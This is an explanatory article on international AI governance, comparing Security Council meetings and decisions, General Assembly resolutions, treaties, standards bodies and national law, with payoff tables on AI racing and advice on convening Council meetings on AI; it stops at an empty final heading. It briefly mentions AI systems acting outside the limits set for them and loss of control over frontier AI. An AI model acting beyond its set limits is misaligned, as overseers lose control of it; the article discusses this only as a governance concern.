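# High-level meetings, treaties, standards bodies and national law in international AI governance

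## Meetings, treaties, standards and national law: what each one is

International AI governance is the attempt by governments, international organisations and AI companies to agree on limits for AI systems whose effects cross borders, and to make sure they are followed. On 23 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face (a platform where developers share models) spoke to ministers at the United Nations Security Council, which made no rule that day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", The Indian Express reported.

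A meeting where ministers listen to invited speakers sets an agenda: it gets a problem noticed, described in shared words and assigned to someone, but creates no obligations. A company that carries on as before after such a meeting has broken no rule. Rulemaking means writing requirements that named actors must meet, or that others expect them to meet, with some way to tell whether they do. Most of what Amodei asked for, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), was rulemaking: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. A ban that binds states requires a treaty or a binding Council decision. Standards bodies write common tests, and a duty to report incidents needs law that applies to companies.

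Lawyers also distinguish hard law, which is legally binding, from soft law, which consists of written commitments by states or companies that are not. This distinction does not match the one between agenda-setting and rulemaking. For example, UN member states have agreed eleven voluntary norms for their conduct in cyberspace, including that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts online. These norms are soft law, but they tell states what others expect of them. It is harder to catch a state that falls short. Attackers can hide where an operation came from, and even tracing it to a particular device may not reveal who ordered it, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a New York research group that follows the Council. The norms are therefore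 a weak form of rulemaking. A treaty, by contrast, can be legally binding but require nothing more definite than "cooperation".

### The Security Council

The Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can invite other states, officials, experts and company executives to speak, but only the 15 members can vote.

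Any Security Council decision that goes to a vote needs nine votes in favour. On all but procedural questions, a single vote against by a permanent member defeats the draft, and this power is the veto. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain and let it pass, according to the United Nations' *Voting System* page. Seven elected members can also block a draft together by withholding their votes, since that leaves at most eight in favour. Much of the veto's practical effect comes before any vote, when sponsors shelve a draft because they expect a permanent member to reject it. Diplomats call this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto, and voting statistics do not capture it, as Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) cautions.

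Putting a subject on the Security Council's agenda and inviting someone to speak about it are procedural matters. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that procedural decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed, which is one reason a meeting on AI is much easier to get than a decision on AI. However, the Council's president, an office that rotates monthly among the members, consults the others first and sometimes drops a meeting they cannot agree on. The United States could not have vetoed the September meeting, but it could veto any resolution that followed. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

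A thematic meeting of the Security Council covers a subject such as AI, whereas most Council business concerns a particular conflict or country. It is a high-level meeting when ministers or heads of government attend. In a briefing, invited speakers present and Council members respond with statements, usually from prepared texts. In an open debate, states outside the Council can also speak. An Arria-formula meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice, is an informal gathering of Council members with outside speakers. One member can call it without the others' consent, and it produces no Council decision.

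Formal meetings need not produce anything either. If members do want a text, they can choose from three main kinds. A resolution goes to a vote under the rules above, and the Council uses it to impose sanctions and authorise force. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all 15 members, and the president reads it out or issues it in their name. It is a formal decision but weaker than a resolution. A press statement also needs the agreement of all 15 but is not a decision. Because the weaker texts need wider agreement, one elected member can hold up a presidential statement but cannot stop a resolution alone.

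Speeches at a thematic meeting create no obligations. The Council's strongest binding tool is a decision under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to the peace. The Council can adopt a resolution containing such a decision at a thematic meeting, but it does not have to. It must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. This is a political judgement that needs no court's agreement, and the Council has stretched "threat to the peace" from wars between states to terrorism, pandemics and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Charter's main provisions on peace and security concern effects, whatever the means. There is therefore no obvious legal obstacle to the Council's finding that some use of AI, or some loss of control over it, threatens the peace, but it would be hard to win the vote.

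After making that finding, the Council can use Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications links or breaking off diplomatic relations. The list is open-ended. Security Council Report notes that some writers on cyber operations read the article's reference to "other means of communication" as textual support for measures against digital networks. The drafters of 1945, however, plainly had telegraphs and radio in mind. If such measures would not be enough, Article 42 allows military action.

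Members of the UN promised in Article 25 to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so a Chapter VII decision binds all of them, including those that voted against it or had no seat on the Council at the time. The Council usually creates an obligation when it "decides" something and makes a recommendation when it "calls upon" states to act, and one resolution often does both. But the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in 1971 that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions that the Council invoked.

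Enforcement falls to the member states, either all of them or those the Council picks. For sanctions, the Council usually sets up a committee to oversee the measures and a panel of experts to report on evasion. It has no inspectors who could enter an AI laboratory, and to change what a company does, it would have to oblige states to act through their own law. A Council member that is a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes under Chapter VII. China and the United States, the two leading powers in AI development, can therefore each veto enforcement measures aimed at themselves or at their own developers.

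### The General Assembly

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote and none with a veto. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and most other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly can discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, which makes it the easier forum for a subject as broad as AI. But its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, so a state that votes for a resolution on safe AI and then does nothing may have broken a political promise but has not broken any law.

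The Charter also requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question of peace and security that needs action. While the Council is dealing with a dispute or situation, the Assembly may not make recommendations about it unless the Council asks.

The Assembly has firmer powers within the UN itself. It approves the UN budget, divides the cost among members, who must pay their shares, and can create subsidiary bodies. It can therefore set up and fund a group of experts without obliging any government to follow their advice, as it did with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature. States can then take on obligations that an Assembly vote could not impose on them.

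### Treaties

A treaty is a written agreement that, once in force, binds the states that have ratified it. Ratification is a state's formal consent, which in many countries needs a vote in parliament. States choose whether to join the negotiations and, later, whether to join the treaty. Many negotiations use a consensus rule, under which participants adopt a text only if none of them objects, so one reluctant government can weaken the text for everyone and still decline to ratify it.

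Signature comes before ratification, and observers often mistake one for the other. The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and 72 states signed it there. Signing normally signals an intention to join, but it does not oblige a state to carry out the convention's provisions, which take effect only after 40 states have ratified it.

The main difference between treaties and Security Council decisions is that a state consents to each treaty separately. It consents to the Council's authority once, on joining the UN, and must then accept decisions it may strongly oppose. A treaty on AI that the United States or China stayed out of would not restrict that country's developers, except where they did business in states that had joined.

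Whether a treaty works depends heavily on its provisions for verification, which means checking, by inspection or measurement, whether parties do what they promised. Some treaties create an organisation with inspectors, while others rely on governments to report on themselves or leave it to the other parties to complain. States can agree to send disputes to the International Court of Justice, whose judgments bind the parties to the case. If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can go to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. Treaties usually affect companies indirectly, by obliging states to regulate them.

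### Standards bodies

A technical standard is a published specification of how to make, test or manage something. For AI it might define terms, describe how to measure a model's error rate, or list the records a developer should keep. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

Two non-governmental bodies, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national organisations, one for each country, which nominate the experts who write the draft standards. Many of the experts work for companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. The experts work towards consensus, which here means that no important party keeps up an objection. This is a looser test than the consensus rule in treaty talks. The national members then vote.

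The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), by contrast, is a UN agency whose members are states, though companies and universities can join its technical work. Its technical standards are called "Recommendations", and states need not follow them. Security Council Report quotes one Recommendation's definition of cybersecurity in its study of the Council, a small example of how a standards body can supply terms for political debate elsewhere.

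The European counterparts of ISO and IEC are the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Their members, the national standards bodies of the EU states and several neighbouring countries, must adopt each European standard nationally and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. The European Commission can also ask CEN and CENELEC to write standards that support an EU law. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard and published a reference to it, regulators presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The company may prove compliance in another way, but that tends to be slower and less certain. These standards are voluntary and written largely by industry experts, but they can determine much of what a law requires in practice.

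None of these bodies enforces its standards. Customers may require a standard in a contract, private auditors may certify that a company follows it, and a regulator or court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### National law and regulators

National law applies to companies most directly. A legislature passes a statute, or a ministry or agency issues rules under powers granted by statute, and these bind people and firms within the state's jurisdiction whether or not they agreed to them. A regulator is the public authority that applies such rules. Depending on its powers, it can demand documents, inspect, fine, or take a product off the market, and the courts hear appeals. European Union law also belongs here for most purposes, because EU regulations apply directly to companies in all member states.

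National law is limited by a country's territory and by the political will within it. China requires clear labels on AI-generated content, while President Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation. A developer can therefore face a legal duty in one market and none in another for the same product.

The table sets the instruments side by side, with the Security Council's two very different uses in separate rows.

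| Instrument | Who takes part | How it decides | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council thematic meeting | 15 members, invited speakers, sometimes other states | Need not decide anything; a presidential or press statement needs all 15 | Nobody, unless the Council adopts a binding resolution there | Nobody, unless there is such a resolution |
| Security Council decision under Chapter VII | 15 members | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | All UN member states | Member states; Council committees oversee sanctions |
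| General Assembly resolution | 193 member states | Majority, or two-thirds on peace and security | Nobody, apart from budget and internal UN matters | Nobody |
| Treaty | States that choose to negotiate and join | Often consensus on the text, then ratification state by state | States that ratify, once it is in force | The parties, plus any inspectors or court the treaty provides for |
| Technical standard | National standards bodies and their experts; states at the ITU | Broad agreement on a draft, then approval by members | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Customers, auditors, regulators and courts |
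| National law | Legislators and officials of one state, or of the EU | Legislative vote, or agency rules under a statute | People and companies within the jurisdiction | Regulators and courts |

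## Deciding which instrument a problem needs

When choosing an instrument for an AI problem, it is safer to start by identifying what keeps governments or companies from already doing the right thing. People who want action often pick the instrument first, as when a minister proposes a summit or a lawyer proposes a treaty.

### The questions, in order

The right instrument depends on the obstacle. If ministers have not noticed a problem, or have given nobody the job of dealing with it, a high-level meeting works well. If they have noticed it but disagree about how dangerous it is, they lack shared facts, and an expert body they all trust will help more than further speeches. If everyone is willing but practices are incompatible, so that a test result from one country means nothing in another, the remedy is a technical standard or an agreed definition. The hardest obstacle is a reason to cheat,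 where one party gains by breaking a rule that the others keep. Someone then has to check compliance and penalize violations, which points to a treaty with verification, national law or a binding Security Council decision.

The choice of instrument depends partly on who must act. The law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) stresses in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms decide what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. A treaty or Council decision aimed at the leading firms still needs national laws to put it into effect, but those firms are based in very few jurisdictions, so a handful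 of laws could cover most frontier development.

The choice of instrument depends partly on whether others can see if an actor complies. Anyone can read a statute, and exporters soon notice a tariff, but outsiders can see what a laboratory runs on its own computers only if the laboratory or a government lets them in.

The choice of instrument depends partly on how soon it is needed. Treaties are slow, and they get slower as more states join the talks. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of trade negotiations. The 1947 round took 19 countries eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree a 38% cut. They expect negotiations to be slower still where a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or where governments know less than companies do,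 and both are true of AI. Anything needed within a year will have to come from a national legislature, a regulator, a small group of like-minded states or the companies themselves.

The choice of instrument depends partly on whether one state can block it, by a veto or under a consensus rule. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so the sponsors took the idea to the OECD, a larger organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The move made sense because the panel could begin work outside the G7. When the state that objects is also the state that must change its conduct, moving to a new forum produces a text but doesn't solve the problem.

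### Two payoff tables

Game theory can distinguish more exactly between incompatible practices and an incentive to cheat. Each cell in the tables below gives illustrative payoffs, first for Country 1 and then for Country 2, and higher numbers are better. Suppose two countries must each choose a definition of a reportable AI incident. Country 1 prefers a narrow definition and Country 2 a broad one, but both mainly want their records to match.

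| | Country 2 uses narrow | Country 2 uses broad |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 uses narrow | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Country 1 uses broad | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the two countries settle on the narrow definition, Country 2 gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have preferred. Switching to the broad definition alone would give it 0, so it stays, and neither side needs inspectors. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, called such problems coordination and described their solutions as self-enforcing, whereas collaboration needs ways to catch cheating and secure compliance. Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that any method of picking out one option will produce compliance in a simple coordination problem. Announcing the choice at a meeting can be enough.

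Now suppose that the two countries are deciding whether to hold back the development of a dangerous AI capability or race for it.

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

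When both sides are exercising restraint, one that cheats raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Let *p* be the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, in the same units. Cheating is then worth 5 − *pF* on average, so the penalty deters it only if *F* is greater than 2/*p*. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 4. With a 10% chance, it must exceed 20, which is four times the full payoff from cheating. Better inspection can therefore substitute for harsher punishment and is probably easier to negotiate, but a speech provides neither detection nor a penalty.

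If the only punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing too, a cheat who is caught drops from a payoff of 5 to 1. At a 50% chance of detection, the average payoff from cheating is 3, the same as from honesty. If the cheat keeps any lead after being discovered, cheating is the better choice at those odds.

Repeating the game can make restraint the better choice. Suppose that each country restrains until the other races and then races in every later round, and that each country detects any breach after one round. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, steady restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is worth more when *d* is above one half. Stein doubted that international politics often meets such conditions, because states fear for their survival and the stakes are high. This doubt applies with some force to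 AI, because a government that expects a lead to be decisive has little reason to care about later rounds.

The two tables are simplifications, and sorting each problem into one or the other would be misleading. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to treating every cooperation problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states can nearly always write an agreement in many ways and rank them differently, so they first have to bargain over which one to adopt and then have to enforce it. The two stages interact. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating becomes less attractive, but the terms also matter for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out. Even the incident table contains a dispute over whose definition to adopt, and two stubborn delegations could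 leave the meeting without agreeing on one.

### Whether a meeting can change what states want

The best argument for meetings is that they can change the payoffs, which the calculations so far take as given. Suppose that evidence presented to ministers persuades both governments that a lone racer would probably lose control of what it built, and that this cuts the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2. Restraint is now the best response to restraint, 3 against 2, though racing is still the best response to racing. If a government thinks the other will restrain with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from restraint and 1 + *q* from racing, so it restrains when *q* is above one half. Reassurance alone can raise *q* above that threshold, and a meeting is a reasonable place to offer it. But a government that still privately valued a solo lead at 5 would offer the same reassurance.

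A slower kind of change works through norms, which Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define as standards of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They describe three stages. First, committed individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some states to adopt a norm. Many other states then copy the early adopters because they feel pressure to conform, want to look legitimate, or have leaders who want to raise their own self-esteem. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation, such as the UN, that gives them information and an audience.

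Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that states rarely start copying a norm rapidly until about a third of them have adopted it. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the first women's rights convention in the United States, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines reached 60 states in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. It also matters which states join, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For land mines, these included Britain and France, which both produced the mines and came to support the ban in mid-1997.

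The threshold is a tentative hypothesis drawn from past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why the tipping happens. For frontier AI, the number of states that accept a norm is an even weaker guide than usual, because a norm of restraint could win over 65 governments, a third of the UN's membership, without including one that hosts a leading developer. Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish the existence of a norm from any change in conduct. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence that it recognised the norm against them, even though it did not remove the mines.

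### How binding the text should be

Once states want a written commitment, they must choose how hard to make it. Lawyers ask whether a text is legally binding, while the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal look at three features: how strongly it obliges states, how precise it is, and how far states delegate its interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. Law is hard when all three are high and becomes softer as any of them falls, so a binding but vague treaty counts as soft under their definition. Hard law makes promises more credible, but softer forms are easier to agree on, require governments to give up less sovereignty, allow compromise between states that want different things, and leave room to learn when the right rule is uncertain.

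Guzman and Meyer, who use the lawyers' definition of soft law, explain why states that sincerely want to cooperate may still avoid a binding text. A state that breaks one loses reputation and may face retaliation, and no other state gains what it loses. Binding rules therefore prevent more breaches, but each remaining breach does more harm to the states as a group. Guzman and Meyer also suggest that soft law is easier to update, since a state can openly depart from an outdated rule to push the others into changing it, though this also makes it easier for states to cheat. The argument about updating is strong for AI, because a threshold based on today's models may soon be useless. It favours putting the basic duty in binding law and the technical detail in a standard that experts can revise.

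Soft law can hold even in an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers in 1979 and never ratified it, but for several years each followed its limits as long as the other did. The lack of ratification mattered less because each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

### One organisation or many

In the study of international relations, a regime is the set of principles, rules and procedures that states expect each other to follow in some area. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) describes climate policy as a regime complex, a loosely linked set of narrower regimes with no overall architecture. Keohane and Victor expect one comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful states want similar things across a broad area. Where interests diverge, a push for a single body is likely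 to fail and may distract governments from smaller agreements that would work. They cite research finding that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had done more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, which governments wrote for that purpose.

This is a case for regime complexes over any comprehensive regime that states would actually accept, and it is a modest one. Keohane and Victor warn that scattered institutions can multiply the points at which someone can block action. They propose six criteria for judging a complex:

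- coherence: its parts support each other
- accountability: someone can hold actors to a standard and sanction them
- effectiveness: the rules are appropriate and actors mostly follow them
- determinacy: actors can tell what the rules require
- sustainability: only a large shock would break the arrangement
- epistemic quality: the rules fit the science and can change with it

The climate arrangements of 2010 scored low on all six.

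Proposals for a central AI body usually copy an existing one. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schemes modelled on the UN's climate science panel, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the physics laboratory CERN. Cihon and colleagues set out the arguments for and against a central body. In its favour, a central body has political weight. For example, fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization's rules has led the drafters of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures altogether. A central body also saves money and helps poorer states and charities, which cannot send people to a dozen forums. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to correct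 this.

But a central body is slow to create and gives lobbyists a single target. It also has to trade off wide membership against strong obligations. Negotiators put few legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but locking in a bad one may be worse than fragmentation.

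Having many bodies also allows forum shopping, in which an actor picks the forum likely to give it the result it wants. It may move an issue to another body, abandon a body, create a new one, or work in several at once and play them off against each other. Rich states moved the issue of intellectual property in trade from the UN Conference on Trade and Development to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. A government can also send a problem to a forum with little power to placate voters. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful cases of forum shopping. But weaker actors have used it too, and campaigners got their land-mine ban by leaving a stalled negotiation for a new one.

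The debate has since moved from institutional design towards power. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) defends networks of overlapping bodies, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage water and fisheries. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) examines a body that China proposed in 2025, using the idea that dissatisfied states build rival institutions to contest existing rules. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that a regime complex describes commercial AI, but holds that military and strategic AI lies outside any such system, because the rival blocs have incompatible goals that no better institution would reconcile. This claim is too strong, since Washington and Moscow were opposed blocs in 1979 and still agreed on arms limits that both preferred to none. Their rivalry does mean, however, that the problem cannot be treated as one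 of coordination alone.

Chesterman's objection is more damaging. In a review of a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, he argues that writers keep explaining why "we" need global governance without showing why the states and companies that hold power would create it. He would leave bias and ordinary product safety largely to existing human rights and liability law. In his view, the real gaps are the lack of red lines against AI that humans could not control and the lack of rules that keep an AI system's actions traceable to a person, company or state. A world AI organisation would take on much more than these two problems, which need different instruments.

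### Three AI problems

A shared definition of an AI incident would cover, roughly, any event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm or acts outside the limits set for it. The obstacle is that existing practices are incompatible. A meeting of regulators could choose a definition and a standards body could write it down, within a year or two if companies do not prolong the argument over how much it should cover. No single government could stop the others from adopting it, and anyone could check whether a law or form uses the agreed wording. Getting developers to report their incidents requires national law, since a firm may gain by staying quiet.

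The ban on using AI to build biological weapons that Amodei asked the Security Council for in September would add little as a treaty unless it came with inspection. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method, but it has no inspection system. The larger gap concerns individuals and small groups, and the developers whose models might help them. A regulator can test whether a model gives dangerous help, which is easier than detecting a secret weapons project. National law should therefore come first, requiring tests and safeguards and punishing misuse. One permissive country could undo much of this by hosting an unprotected model that anyone can download, which is the argument for a Security Council decision obliging every state to legislate, as the Council did for weapons of mass destruction in general in 2004. A permanent member could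 veto the decision, but none has an obvious interest in helping terrorists make a pathogen.

A limit on the pace of frontier development is a real example of the situation in the racing table. The actors are a few companies and the governments above them, chiefly those of the United States and China. Neither the Council nor a treaty can do much without both governments. Developers do not even agree on how to measure pace, so violations would be hard to detect at first, and the penalty needed to deter them is correspondingly high. The two governments would also find it hard to agree on terms, since a limit set at today's level would preserve the leader's lead.

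Computing power offers some hope, because few firms supply it and governments can control it. US export controls on advanced chips have constrained access to the hardware that frontier systems need, but such controls are fragile. In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on some models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Chesterman records that its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A workable limit would probably begin with an agreement between the two governments, supported by some means of inspecting large computing sites and by national laws that bind the companies. Meetings could help beforehand by changing what each government believes about the danger and the other's intentions, but they could not enforce the limit.

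### The influence test

Political scientists have long suspected that many agreements record what states were going to do anyway. The same suspicion applies to meetings, whose hosts like to claim whatever happens next. The influence test is a set of three checks on such claims:

1. What text or body followed the meeting?
2. What behaviour changed, and whose?
3. Was the text, body or change already under way before the meeting?

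A resolution, a negotiating mandate or a funded expert group counts toward the first check, but a chair's summary counts for little. The second requires a named actor to do something different, such as a parliament passing a law or a company delaying a release, and more speeches on the subject are not enough. The third requires looking for earlier drafts, budgets and announcements. If the work had already begun, the meeting may still deserve credit for speeding it up, but anyone who claims this should be able to identify which step happened sooner as a result.

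The talks on autonomous weapons show that the checks can give different results. In 2013 a UN special rapporteur, an independent expert reporting to the organisation, called for a moratorium. States took up the subject the next year under an existing treaty on conventional weapons, and a group of government experts has met annually since 2017, so the talks pass the first check. On the second, the result is poor so far. Chesterman finds that states' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments has tended to fall as their ability to deploy such weapons rises. On the third, campaigners had been organising since about 2009, so the 2013 call helped an effort that was already under way.

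The timing of a check also matters. Someone who applied the second check to votes for women in 1880 would have found almost nothing, so a recent meeting that fails it has only failed so far, unless the problem itself had a deadline.

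## Convening a Security Council meeting on AI, and what such meetings have produced

Any member of the Security Council can get a meeting on AI if it plans ahead and needs little agreement from the other 14. In its March 2026 study, Security Council Report counted 23 Council meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal. The Council adopted one text devoted to technology in that period, a presidential statement in October 2024. Informal meetings cannot adopt anything, so a fairer measure is one text from about eight formal meetings, which is still low. Understanding why would help someone planning a meeting choose its form.

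### Preparing the meeting

The simplest way to get a formal meeting is to hold the Council's monthly presidency, which rotates in English alphabetical order. An elected member presides once or twice in its two-year term and knows the month well in advance. France presided in September 2026, Greece in October and Latvia in November, and each convened a high-level meeting on technology. Companies, charities and governments outside the Council have to persuade a member with an upcoming presidency to convene a meeting.

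The president can convene a meeting on AI under the existing agenda item "maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough for almost any theme and was used for the AI meetings of December 2024 and September 2025. A separate item for AI would need more consensus among the permanent members than currently exists, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

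The president then writes a concept note, a short paper that explains why the subject concerns peace and security and what speakers should address. South Korea sent its note for the debate of 24 September 2025 to the Secretary-General on 18 September, and the UN issued it as a Council document, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Six days is short notice for a foreign ministry that has to clear a speech. A convener who wants speakers to answer particular questions rather than make general remarks about opportunities and risks should probably circulate a draft weeks earlier.

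The concept note is also the convener's best chance to set the terms of the discussion. When Ukraine called an informal meeting on hybrid wars in March 2017, its note defined hybrid warfare, without needing a vote, as the coordinated use of military, quasi-military and non-military means, including cyber technologies, against particular weak points. Greece made a narrower case for its debate of 29 October 2026 on emerging technology and maritime security, which El Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة على أمن الملاحة* described. Greece argued that cheap drones, unmanned vessels and cyber tools could let armed groups with little conventional strength disrupt shipping, and therefore food and energy supplies. A sceptical member can accept that more easily than a claim about AI in general, because the Council already deals with attacks on ships.

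### Choosing a format

An open debate suits a convener who wants many governments on record, since any UN member can ask to speak. South Korea was still planning a briefing at the end of August, according to Security Council Report's forecast, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By the eve of the meeting, the plan had changed to an open debate, according to the organization's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The meeting lasted just over three hours, and the Secretary-General and two professors spoke before the delegations. A wide list of speakers helps a convener who hopes to take the subject to the General Assembly later, and it partly answers the complaint that 15 states are speaking for everyone. But it leaves hardly any time for questions to the experts.

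A briefing gives the invited speakers and the 15 members more time to speak, but most other countries can only listen. Britain, the United States and France all chose this format for their AI meetings. France also scheduled its meeting for the week in September when foreign ministers come to New York for the General Assembly, which makes it much easier to get ministers to attend.

An Arria-formula meeting does not need other members' consent, so it suits a subject that one of them wants to keep out of formal meetings, or a first discussion of an unfamiliar subject. Albania and the United Arab Emirates used this format in December 2023 to examine the effect of AI on hate speech and disinformation. The convener can invite speakers whom members might resist in a formal meeting, but other members can send a junior diplomat or nobody.

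An informal interactive dialogue is a private conversation between Council members and invited guests, with no official record. The Council held one on 2 September 2026 about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. This format is probably the best for teaching diplomats how something works, because they can ask basic questions that they would not ask on camera, but it does not put governments on record.

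### Choosing the briefers

The Council invites officials, experts and executives under rule 39 of its rules of procedure. The president proposes the names and declares the matter decided if nobody objects. The choice of speakers does much to determine what members hear. In December 2024 the United States invited Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who told the Council that there was no evidence that existing AI posed an existential risk. In September 2026 France invited Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and he called the dangers "real and imminent". AI had become far more capable in between, but the two men had disagreed for years, so a convener who knew their views could predict much of the meeting.

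Company briefers know the technology best, but they also have products to sell. LeCun told governments that the models on which others build should be free and open, while his employer was giving away its Llama models. In 2026 Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, also asked for more open-source AI. Their advice may still be right, but a company briefer should appear alongside someone who can contradict them on technical points, as Bengio did. He told the Council that the companies were racing by choice and could slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio has a stake too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches AI designed to be safe, and had recommended such projects to the Council a year earlier.

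No Chinese developer briefed the Council in September 2026, although China and the United States lead the field. Delangue told members that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against a cyberattack because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The meeting was meant to prepare common rules for frontier AI, and it would have gained from hearing what a Chinese laboratory was willing to disclose.

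### Deciding whether to seek a text

Council presidents usually struggle to get every member to agree on a text, as Estonia did in 2021. It held the presidency that June and chaired the Council's first formal debate on cyber threats, for which it had drafted a presidential statement. The 15 members did not all agree to the draft, and Estonia dropped it after the debate. The speeches stayed on the record, but announcing a text and then withdrawing it also shows publicly that the members are divided. Security Council Report attributes the shortage of formal texts to divisions among member states, particularly the permanent members.

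Switzerland secured a presidential statement in October 2024. It covered science, technology and innovation, according to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies*, which is a much broader subject than AI or cyber operations. A broad subject makes it easier for 15 governments to agree, because few of them have to give anything up. It also makes it hard to name anything that a government had to do differently afterwards.

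The Council can also address technology less directly, in texts on other subjects. On 11 September 2026 it marked 25 years since the 2001 attacks on the United States, and members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over the statement's references to specific groups and its new language on technology. Members wanted the statement for other reasons, so any member that objected to the technology language had to weigh that objection against the whole text. In an earlier case, on peacekeeping, the Council in 2021 recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for its missions.

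Diplomats call wording that the Council has already accepted "agreed language", and it is easier to use again. Security Council Report recommends that the UN Secretariat keep a running collection of such wording on technology, and its study includes a first version. A government that wants the Council to say something about AI would probably gain more from a sentence in a counter-terrorism or sanctions text than from a general statement, because the Council regularly returns to those subjects and has committees and experts working on them.

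A convener can also choose not to seek an agreed text from the Council. It might publish its own summary or collect voluntary commitments from willing members, another of Security Council Report's proposals. Neither would be a Council decision. Not seeking a text was a sensible choice for a meeting on AI alone in 2026, because the United States opposed anything that resembled global governance of AI.

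### The meetings from 2023 to 2025

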